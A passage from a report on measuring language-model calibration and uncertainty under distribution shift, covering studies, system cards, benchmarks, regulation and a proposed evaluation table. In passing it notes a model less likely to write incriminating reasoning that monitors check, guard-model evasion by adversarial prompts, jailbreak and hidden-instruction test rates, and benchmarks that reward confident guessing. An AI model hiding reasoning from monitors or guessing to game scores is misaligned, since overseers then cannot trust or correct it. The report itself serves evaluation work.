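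Before that training, the model was already more confident on average on SimpleQA, where it got 96% of questions wrong, than on GPQA, where it got most questions right. Mean confidence must lie between ECE minus accuracy and ECE plus accuracy, so it was at least 0.85 on SimpleQA and at most 0.79 on GPQA.

CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues' own method, has the model state its confidence twice. The number before reasoning should match the share of attempts at that question that succeed. The number after the answer should match whether this particular answer is right. Each earns a reward of

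1 − (p − t)²,

where p is the stated confidence and t its target. Suppose six of eight attempts at a problem succeed. The target before reasoning is then 0.75 for all eight, while the target afterwards is 1 for the six and 0 for the other two. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, so overstating confidence doesn't pay.

The gains carried over to unfamiliar questions better than one might expect from training on mathematics alone, but they were incomplete. On SimpleQA, the 30-billion-parameter model's mean confidence was still between 0.35 and 0.45, while it got one answer in twenty right. The 7-billion-parameter model's ECE on GPQA fell to 0.093, but its AUROC there was only 0.585, so its confidence was of little use for choosing which answers to check.

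Two of the comparisons show why familiar questions are a poor basis for choosing between methods. Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets in the 7-billion-parameter model, so that each number was trained on the other's target. The swapped version had a slightly lower ECE than the original on familiar mathematics (0.024 compared with 0.028) but a much higher one on SimpleQA (0.529 compared with 0.296).

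The other comparison was with a version of the 30-billion model that stated its confidence only before reasoning, a simplified form of an earlier method. Its ECE on familiar mathematics was 0.023, almost the same as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508. Its ECE and Brier scores on all four sets are consistent with a model that gives every answer a confidence of about 0.805, which is close to this version's accuracy on the mathematics problems (82.8%). On SimpleQA, the same constant produced an ECE of 0.756. Training can evidently produce a model like the hypothetical constant one at the start of this report.

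Jin and colleagues instead reduce overconfidence by fine-tuning a model to keep its error on the training task low while spreading its probability more evenly on held-out questions, which need no labels. They report that the method's advantage is clearest outside the training domain. They chose their four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters because preference training had left them notably miscalibrated, so the results do not show how common overconfidence is. The method suits only overconfident models, because spreading an underconfident model's probability more evenly would worsen its calibration.

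### Does confidence survive rewording?

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They kept each question fixed and worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the confidence across all wordings that led to an equivalent answer. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average of these standard deviations, so a score of 0.95 means the average standard deviation is 5 percentage points.

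They also sampled ten answers to a single wording and compared the confidence values. Sensitivity is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Each cell gives the SciQ result first, then the PopQA result. SciQ is a set of science questions, and PopQA asks about many obscure people, places and works.

| Confidence | ECE | Robustness | Sensitivity |
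|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.15, 0.61 | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Token probabilities | 0.08, 0.39 | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.17, 0.20 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is right | 0.15, 0.33 | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.18, 0.25 |
| Probe that reads only the question | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.00, 0.00 |

Rewording the instruction hardly affected confidence. Across all ten methods, robustness on the two sets was between 0.89 and 0.99. Changing the questions hurt calibration far more. The ECE of stated confidence was four times as high on PopQA as on SciQ, even though its robustness to rewording was nearly perfect on both.

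Low sensitivity is the more awkward finding. If a model names one capital city in one run and a different one in the next, at least one answer is wrong, but the stated confidence will usually be about the same for both. Xia and colleagues use a simulation to explain why ordinary measures miss this. Their simulated estimator bases its confidence on the exact difficulty of each question, without using the answer. It gets an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which most developers would be happy with, but a sensitivity of 0. Such an estimator can help an operator decide which questions to send to a person, but it can't help anyone choose between two candidate answers.

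The test is milder than real rewording because it changes only the instruction, while users also change the question. Xia and colleagues also left cases where a new wording changed the answer out of the robustness score. They excluded agreement-based confidence because their own measures depend on repeated answers. The probe's low ECE on PopQA doesn't show that it stays calibrated under shift, since it was trained on labelled questions from the same datasets as the test questions.

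### Medical questions in English and Arabic

In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested Qwen2.5 and the Arabic-adapted Jais, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The English test had 2,816 multiple-choice questions and the Arabic test had 4,927. Each model's confidence was the highest probability it assigned to any option letter.

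| | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.1% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 30.8% |
| Mean confidence | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.611 | 0.618 |
| ECE | 0.386 | 0.486 | 0.242 | 0.309 |
| Fitted temperature | 8.7 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| ECE after scaling | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| AUROC | 0.734 | 0.646 | 0.600 | 0.579 |

Qwen was more than 99% confident in its answers to 68.9% of the English questions and got 65.6% of those right. In Arabic, it was that confident on 54.6% of the questions and got 52.0% of those right. Both models' probabilities had worse Brier scores than assigning equal probability to every option.

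Qwen's accuracy was 13 points lower on the Arabic test than on the English one, but its mean confidence was only 3 points lower. For Jais, accuracy was 6 points lower and confidence slightly higher. This pattern resembles that of the overconfident model in the invented example. The two tests aren't translations of each other, and they differ in subject, apparent level and number of options, so Mariya does not attribute the gap to language. Whatever the cause, an operator needs to know that confidence did not track accuracy from one set of medical questions to another.

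Temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error, but Mariya fitted a separate temperature for each test using labelled questions from that test. Jin and colleagues argue that a temperature fitted on one dataset often doesn't transfer to another. Mariya's fitted temperatures allow a rough estimate of how much confidence would change if a model's English temperature were used on Arabic questions. With only two answer options, a gap between raw scores that gives a confidence of 0.70 at the model's Arabic temperature would give 0.81 at its English temperature for Jais and 0.74 for Qwen.

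Scaling also couldn't improve the ranking of answers by confidence. If Qwen answered only the 20% of questions on which it was most confident, it would get 9.8% of them wrong in English and 35.4% in Arabic. Jais's ECE of 0.042 is unimpressive because its scaled confidence in Arabic was close to 0.3 for 98% of the test questions in one of the random splits.

An evaluator measuring confidence in a new language can miss large changes in a model's chosen answers by looking only at the totals. Jais often answered with Arabic letters instead of Latin ones. Whether Mariya counted those letters changed the chosen option on 35.4% of the Arabic questions, but accuracy, ECE and AUROC stayed nearly the same.

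### Guard models

A guard model's confidence can determine whether a prompt reaches the main model, goes to a person or gets blocked. Many guard models are language models that output a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", so the probabilities of those words serve as the model's confidence.

In 2024, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* compared several guard models on a range of benchmarks. The models were miscalibrated on both prompts and responses, and tended to be overconfident. A guard could also be reasonably calibrated on responses from one language model and much less so on responses from another. An operator who replaces the assistant behind a guard model should therefore recheck the guard's calibration, even if the guard itself hasn't changed. Prompts written to get past the guard, an adversarial form of distribution shift, made calibration worse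 still. These findings may not hold for newer guard models.

Benchmarks can mislead about guard models in another way, which follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose half the prompts in a benchmark are harmful and a guard is perfectly calibrated on it. A score of 0.9 is then nine times as common among harmful prompts as among harmless ones. If only 1% of prompts are harmful in deployment and each group otherwise looks as it did in the benchmark, the chance that a prompt with this score is harmful is

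(0.01 × 9) / (0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.083.

The guard still ranks prompts just as well, but eleven in twelve of the alarms it scores at 0.9 are false. This is the same level drift as in the heart surgery model, and it can be corrected the same way, by subtracting a constant (here 4.6) from every log-odds. When a wave of misuse raises the share of harmful prompts again, the corrected scores will be too low until someone updates the constant.

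### Long answers, agents and newer models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short answers that a program or a second model can easily mark, such as a letter, a number or a phrase. If a long answer contains twenty separate claims, each 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the whole answer has only a 36% chance of being free of error. A stated confidence of 95% could then be well calibrated for the typical claim but badly overconfident for the whole answer, so an evaluator has to specify which it refers to. Marking each claim also takes far more work than checking a letter.

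Agents pose a further difficulty because their own actions change the situations they face later. If an agent edits the wrong file at step 3, it works on a damaged project from then on, and any confidence it stated at the start applies to a situation that no longer exists. Rabanser and colleagues score agents on calibration, but the studies of new subjects, languages and wordings described above involve no tools or multi-step tasks.

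The models tested also lag behind the best current ones. The newest commercial systems in Tao and colleagues' comparison date from spring 2025, and developers have replaced them several times since. The other experiments mostly use open models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. Newer models are more accurate, which lowers ECE on any fixed set of questions if they keep stating 90% confidence. It is not known whether they state lower confidence on the questions they still get wrong, and outsiders have few ways to find out. Tao and colleagues could not get usable token probabilities for the Claude models, OpenAI's reasoning models or DeepSeek's. Outside evaluators of such systems have to rely on repeated sampling, which is expensive, or on the confidence the model states.

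## What safety evaluations report now, and the case for adding uncertainty under shift

Outside researchers often can't see the output probabilities of the newest commercial models, but the developers can. Developers could therefore measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. The obvious place to publish the results is the system card, which developers release with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards.

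### What system cards measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test for hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. OpenAI ran Astra on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and counted how many of Astra's answers contained any error and how many repeated the flagged one. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use, because the sample contains only cases where earlier models failed. If some of the flagged errors were Sol's own, the sample also favours Astra in the comparison.

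Both measures are error rates that ignore confidence, so the overconfident model and the adjusted model from the first section would get the same score. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. That is a large improvement, but a user would also want to know whether the model sounded sure when it still hallucinated.

Another test in the card comes closer to measuring whether Astra recognises its limits. OpenAI gave it a task that normally requires a web search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final message failed to mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. A deployed system could easily lose access to a tool, but the test only checks whether the model admits the problem and doesn't ask it for a probability.

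OpenAI also considers distribution shift when it measures behaviour. It simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with Sol. It cautions that this is weaker evidence about outside use, because customers' tasks are distributed differently from employees' tasks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports how often the model abstains, or declines to answer, on factual questions that test its memory. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars. If the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, about half of the additional answers were wrong. Reporting only accuracy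 would have hidden those errors. The card's table of contents has headings for factual hallucinations and multilingual performance, but none for calibration or distribution shift.

Some Anthropic system cards vary the language of factual questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on factual honesty in several languages. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for a test in 12 languages, in which 12.1% of answers were wrong and the model was unsure in 55.2% of cases. If the rest were right, the model answered 44.8% of the questions (its coverage) and got 27% of those wrong (its selective risk). Of all these figures, these two come closest to measuring uncertainty under a named shift, but measuring the shift's effect would require coverage and selective risk for each language.

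Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 already breaks some safety results down by subject. In longer conversations, the model handled requests about biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5 did, but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. Breaking down the model's confidence by subject would be just as useful.

Searching these documents for the word "calibration" can mislead. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic uses it for how the model engages with potentially harmful requests, not for confidence. A card can also cover overconfidence without mentioning calibration. *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's card for that model, reports that OpenAI looked for overconfident answers in a sample resembling real traffic and found more than before. OpenAI thought false positives might explain the rise and planned to investigate. Realistic traffic is a good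 place to look, but a count of overconfident answers misses underconfidence.

Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, an older model, reports a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of short factual questions. A single score like this doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

### Benchmarks that look beyond accuracy

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), known as HELM, was one of the first broad evaluations of language models, and it measured calibration alongside accuracy, robustness and four other qualities. More accurate models were better calibrated on one set of questions and worse calibrated on another. But HELM's robustness score measured only accuracy on altered inputs, such as text with typing errors, and not how calibration changed under shift.

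SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its summary score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted ones. For N questions, A attempts and C correct answers, it works out as

F = 2C / (N + A).

Each additional attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if the answer is right, 2 to the numerator. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its probability of being right is greater than F/2, where F is the current score. Suppose a model attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 54 right, for a score of 0.60. Any further guess with more than a 30% chance of being right would raise its expected score. If it guesses on ten more questions and gets four right, its score rises to 0.61, even though the share of its answers that are wrong also rises, from 32.5% to 35.6%.

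Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, using the confidence that models state in their answers. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%, so it was highly confident in most of its wrong answers. These numbers need careful interpretation because the organisers kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, which amounts to choosing a shift that harms those models. Later models may also have a lower calibration error mainly because they answer more questions correctly.

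AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. A model that gets 60 questions right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10 has a hallucination rate of 75%, although it got only 30% of all the questions wrong. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5 as the most capable model at the time, but that the model's hallucination rate rose to 50% because it answered more often when unsure.

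### How accuracy scores reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy-only tests lead models to guess when they are unsure. Under ordinary grading, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular evaluations they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They think adding a few separate hallucination tests can't do much to reduce guessing, because developers train and select models for their scores on the mainstream evaluations.

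When OpenAI announced the paper, it illustrated the problem with two of its 2025 models. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, answering 24% of questions correctly compared with 22%. But o4-mini answered 75% of questions incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% incorrectly and abstained on the remaining 52%.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence target t in the instructions and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

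p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a target of 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3 and at 0.9 it is 9.

The invented models show why the size of the penalty matters. With a target of 0.9, each wrong answer loses 9 points, and the overconfident model answers the 60 questions on which its confidence is 0.95. It scores 57 − 3 × 9 = 30 on familiar data but 48 − 12 × 9 = −60 after the shift. The adjusted model abstains on everything after the shift and scores 0. With a target of 0.5, each wrong answer loses 1 point, and both models score 36 after the shift, whether or not the adjusted model gives the answers it holds at exactly 0.50 confidence. AA-Omniscience uses the same 1-point penalty, so it would rate the two models equally. A benchmark that penalises wrong answers can therefore still miss a failure that matters to an operator with a strict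 threshold.

### Laws and standards

Official texts already call for much of what a joint report would need. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit or screen job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy, which is close to a duty to report accuracy under named shifts.

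A provider could still list an accuracy figure for each circumstance without reporting whether the model's confidence falls when its accuracy does. This would fit poorly with Article 14, under which the people overseeing a system are expected to interpret its output correctly and avoid relying on it too much. They can't do either at a new hospital if nobody has checked how often predictions made with 0.95 confidence are correct there. A Brier score for each circumstance seems a natural addition to the accuracy metrics.

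Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, developers of the most capable models should apply high scientific and technical rigour when they evaluate severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. This standard leaves them considerable freedom in choosing measures.

In the United States, NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) asks organisations to document how far a system's performance generalises beyond the conditions in which it was developed. It also recommends measures of uncertainty for test results, but error bars on those results would satisfy that recommendation. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI defines confabulation as confidently stated but erroneous content. Taken literally, that definition would require evaluators to measure confidence as well as errors.

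### What a threshold costs when confidence is wrong

The main reason to report uncertainty under shift is that operators use confidence to decide what happens next. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 decisions in the same proportions as the invented example, 6,000 with a confidence of 0.95 and 4,000 with a confidence of 0.60. A wrong decision costs €100, and a human check costs €10 and catches every error. A check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 10%, so the firm automatically accepts decisions with a confidence above 0.90.

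The firm should expect 300 errors among the 6,000 accepted decisions. If a shift lowers their actual accuracy to 80%, there will be 1,200.

| | Errors accepted | Cost of errors | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 300 | €30,000 | €40,000 | €70,000 |
| After the shift: overconfident model | 1,200 | €120,000 | €40,000 | €160,000 |
| After the shift: adjusted model | 0 | €0 | €100,000 | €100,000 |

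With the overconfident model, automatic acceptance now costs the firm €60,000 more than checking everything. Both models have an accuracy of 68%, so the firm couldn't have predicted this from an accuracy score, even one measured on the shifted data.

A random sample of 100 accepted decisions is enough to detect the failure. The firm should find about 5 errors in the sample, with a standard error of 2.2, but it would find about 20. Getting correct labels for those decisions is harder, and may take weeks in a hospital.

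Within a single task, an agent also has to choose whether to commit to a step, verify it or abstain. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a choice that should minimise expected loss. Suppose checking a step means a loss of 1 unit and building on a wrong step means a loss of 20. The agent should check whenever the chance of an error is above 5%. If it estimates that chance at 3% when it is really 15%, it skips the check and takes an expected loss of 3 units to save 1.

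Some safeguards depend on the type of action instead of the model's confidence, so they keep working when confidence is unreliable. OpenAI gives Astra a policy that lists when it must get the user's approval, such as before certain purchases or messages. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, the policy reduced the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. However, such rules don't catch mistakes in actions that aren't on the list.

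### Where a model's own confidence matters less

Many safety tests measure what a model can do. For example, Anthropic judges that Opus 5.5 may help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not develop a novel one. A model that can write working instructions is dangerous whether its stated confidence in them is 60% or 95%. Penalising wrong answers could make such a test understate a model's ability, because the model might abstain on questions it would have got right. Capability tests should therefore require an answer and focus on the highest performance testers can obtain.

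Confidence has some relevance even to dangerous capabilities. A model that correctly marks the doubtful steps in a set of instructions is more helpful to someone who lacks the expertise to check them. Good calibration could therefore make a dangerous capability easier to use, which is a reason to measure calibration but not to reward it.

Confidence matters more in the safeguards around a model. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's external work with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour, and its internal monitoring can alert people who can stop a task. If a monitor triggers an alert above some score, the reliability of that score determines how much misbehaviour gets through. Every new model also changes the monitor's input. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check. Guard models can be well calibrated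 on one model's responses and much less so on another's, and the same could happen to a monitor. There is therefore a strong case for testing uncertainty under shift in the classifiers and monitors that a developer relies on to contain weapons knowledge, but only a weak case for doing so in tests of that knowledge.

### Scores that developers could game

If regulators or customers started to judge models by ECE alone, developers could satisfy them with useless confidence values. The constant model from the first section has a perfect ECE, but its AUROC and Brier score reveal the problem. Publishing ECE with a proper score and a ranking measure therefore removes most of the incentive to report such values.

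Selective risk can also be gamed, because a model can keep its error rate very low by answering only the easiest 1% of questions. It is therefore uninformative without coverage, the fraction of questions the model answers. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, a model that always abstains gets 0, and it can only do better by giving answers that are right often enough. Neither reporting coverage nor using this rule stops a developer from training on the test questions, or from fitting a separate temperature on labelled data from each published shift. Evaluators can limit this by keeping some shifts secret.

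### Choosing which shifts to test

No list of shifts can cover all the inputs a deployed model will receive, which limits what a good result can establish. A bad result is informative even when the list is incomplete. For example, if ECE rises to 0.40 on questions in Arabic, an operator in Cairo can use that result without knowing how the model performs under other shifts.

An incomplete list would also improve on current research practice. Devic and colleagues reviewed 40 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty and found that nearly half of the supervised methods, which need labelled examples, had not been tested under distribution shift. They also assessed the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the methods had used. Only two benchmarks combined a meaningful connection to a real task, realistic inputs and questions that people find hard, and none involved decisions where a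 mistake would have serious consequences. Fifteen were multiple choice. In one collection of real conversations with chatbots, only 6.3% of the queries were factual questions.

Evaluators should choose shifts based on how the model will be deployed. If a developer plans to sell a model to hospitals in six countries, the obvious tests use those countries' languages and medical records. Fixed corruptions can supplement these tests with little extra work. To test for shifts that nobody thought of, a developer could reserve one language or subject for the final test. This borrows a practice from security testing. In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for Astra, which try to get the model to ignore its safety rules, an attacker model that played no part in Astra's training wrote half of the prompts.

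### One score in place of several

Estienne and colleagues object to reporting accuracy and uncertainty separately. A user wants to know how good the final decisions will be, including the decision to reject an answer, and a row of separate metrics doesn't tell them. They start from the same reasoning as the firm with its €10 checks. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs γ, the best rule is to accept an answer whenever its probability of being wrong is at most γ, and the average cost is

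coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × γ.

When γ is known, this seems the best single number. The firm's γ is 0.10. Dividing the totals in the table by 10,000 decisions and by €100 gives average costs of 0.16 for the overconfident model and 0.10 for the adjusted one.

A developer who sells to many users doesn't know γ, so Estienne and colleagues average the penalty over all values of γ, with a setting n that determines how much weight each value gets. When accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences, they recommend n = 0, which punishes confident errors most heavily. With n = 0, the penalty for a free-text answer with confidence c is 1 − c if it is right, and 1 − c + ln(1/(1 − c)) if it is wrong. With n = 1, their formula reduces to the binary Brier score plus the error rate.

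| After the shift | n = 0 | n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident model | 0.733 | 0.534 |
| Adjusted model | 0.652 | 0.516 |
| Constant model | 0.685 | 0.538 |

The adjusted model ranks first under both settings, but the other two change places. A single score still involves a choice about which errors matter, and that choice can decide a close comparison. The score also doesn't show a developer whether to fix the answers, their ranking or the level of confidence. The report should give a decision cost as the headline figure for buyers, with the separate measures below it for anyone who has to act on them.

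### Whether people use the numbers

Calibration scores cannot show whether an uncertainty estimate helps people or how best to present it. A well-calibrated 0.80 does no good if a doctor ignores it or treats it as certainty. Devic and colleagues point out that studies with human participants are rare in research on language models' uncertainty. They argue that the usual metrics may have little relation to how much a method helps people, and that researchers know little about how best to present uncertainty.

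But software applies many thresholds without anyone reading the confidence. It accepts the 6,000 decisions at 0.95, and a guard model can block a prompt before a person sees it. In those uses, the quality of the confidence directly affects the error rate. Where a person makes the final decision, the evaluator should test the person and the model together, with and without the confidence displayed, and count the wrong decisions. That test should include shifted cases, since users who have learned to trust the confidence on familiar cases may keep trusting it after it becomes unreliable.

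### What a usable report would contain

The central table of a usable report would have one row for familiar data and one for each named shift and severity. The results below are invented for the overconfident model, with 1,000 independent questions per row. The light blur is a new, milder case, and the heavy blur uses the same proportions as the original shift. The ± values are 95% intervals.

| Condition | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | ECE beyond accuracy loss | Selective risk above 0.90 |
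|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 81% ± 2.4 | 0.125 ± 0.012 | 0 | – | 5% ± 1.7 |
| Light blur | 76% ± 2.6 | 0.156 ± 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.010 ± 0.014 | 10% ± 2.4 |
| Heavy blur | 68% ± 2.9 | 0.214 ± 0.018 | 0.130 | 0.025 ± 0.014 | 20% ± 3.2 |

Coverage is 60% in every row, which is a warning sign, because a model whose confidence fell under blur would have kept fewer answers. The accuracy-controlled comparison in the fifth column excludes the part of ECE that lost accuracy alone would produce. Under light blur, the remainder is too small to distinguish from zero, so lost accuracy could explain the whole rise in ECE. Under heavy blur, the remainder is clearly above zero, and the model has become more confident in its errors. Selective risk has doubled even under light blur, which is a problem for an operator whether or not lost accuracy explains the rise in ECE.

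The report should describe how the evaluators obtained confidence, because a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can differ widely. It should give the binning scheme, the version of the Brier score, the coverage at each threshold and the direction of the calibration gap. If the developer corrected the confidence beforehand, the report should say which data they used and whether any of it came from the shifted sets. Large samples matter most for selective risk, because it is calculated only from the accepted answers.

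Adversarial results should go in a separate table. OpenAI already reports them separately in its jailbreak tests. For a fixed set of prompts, it reports refusal rates with 95% intervals. For attackers that adapt to the model's answers, it counts the model as successful only if it withstands all n attempts, and reports how the success rate changes with n. The two measures can differ greatly. A model that resists 99.79% of attempts, Astra's average in one test of malicious instructions hidden in outside content, would fail at least once in 15 attempts about 3% of the time if attempts were independent. In a different test, on 1,810 selected attacks, the estimated failure rate over 15 attempts was 8.5%.

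A worst-case table for confidence could follow the same pattern, listing the highest selective risk and worst Brier score the search found for each limit on the attacker's changes and each number of attempts. It would also include how much of the model the attacker could see. These values are lower bounds on the true worst case, so averaging them with the results for blur would not give an estimate of any meaningful quantity.
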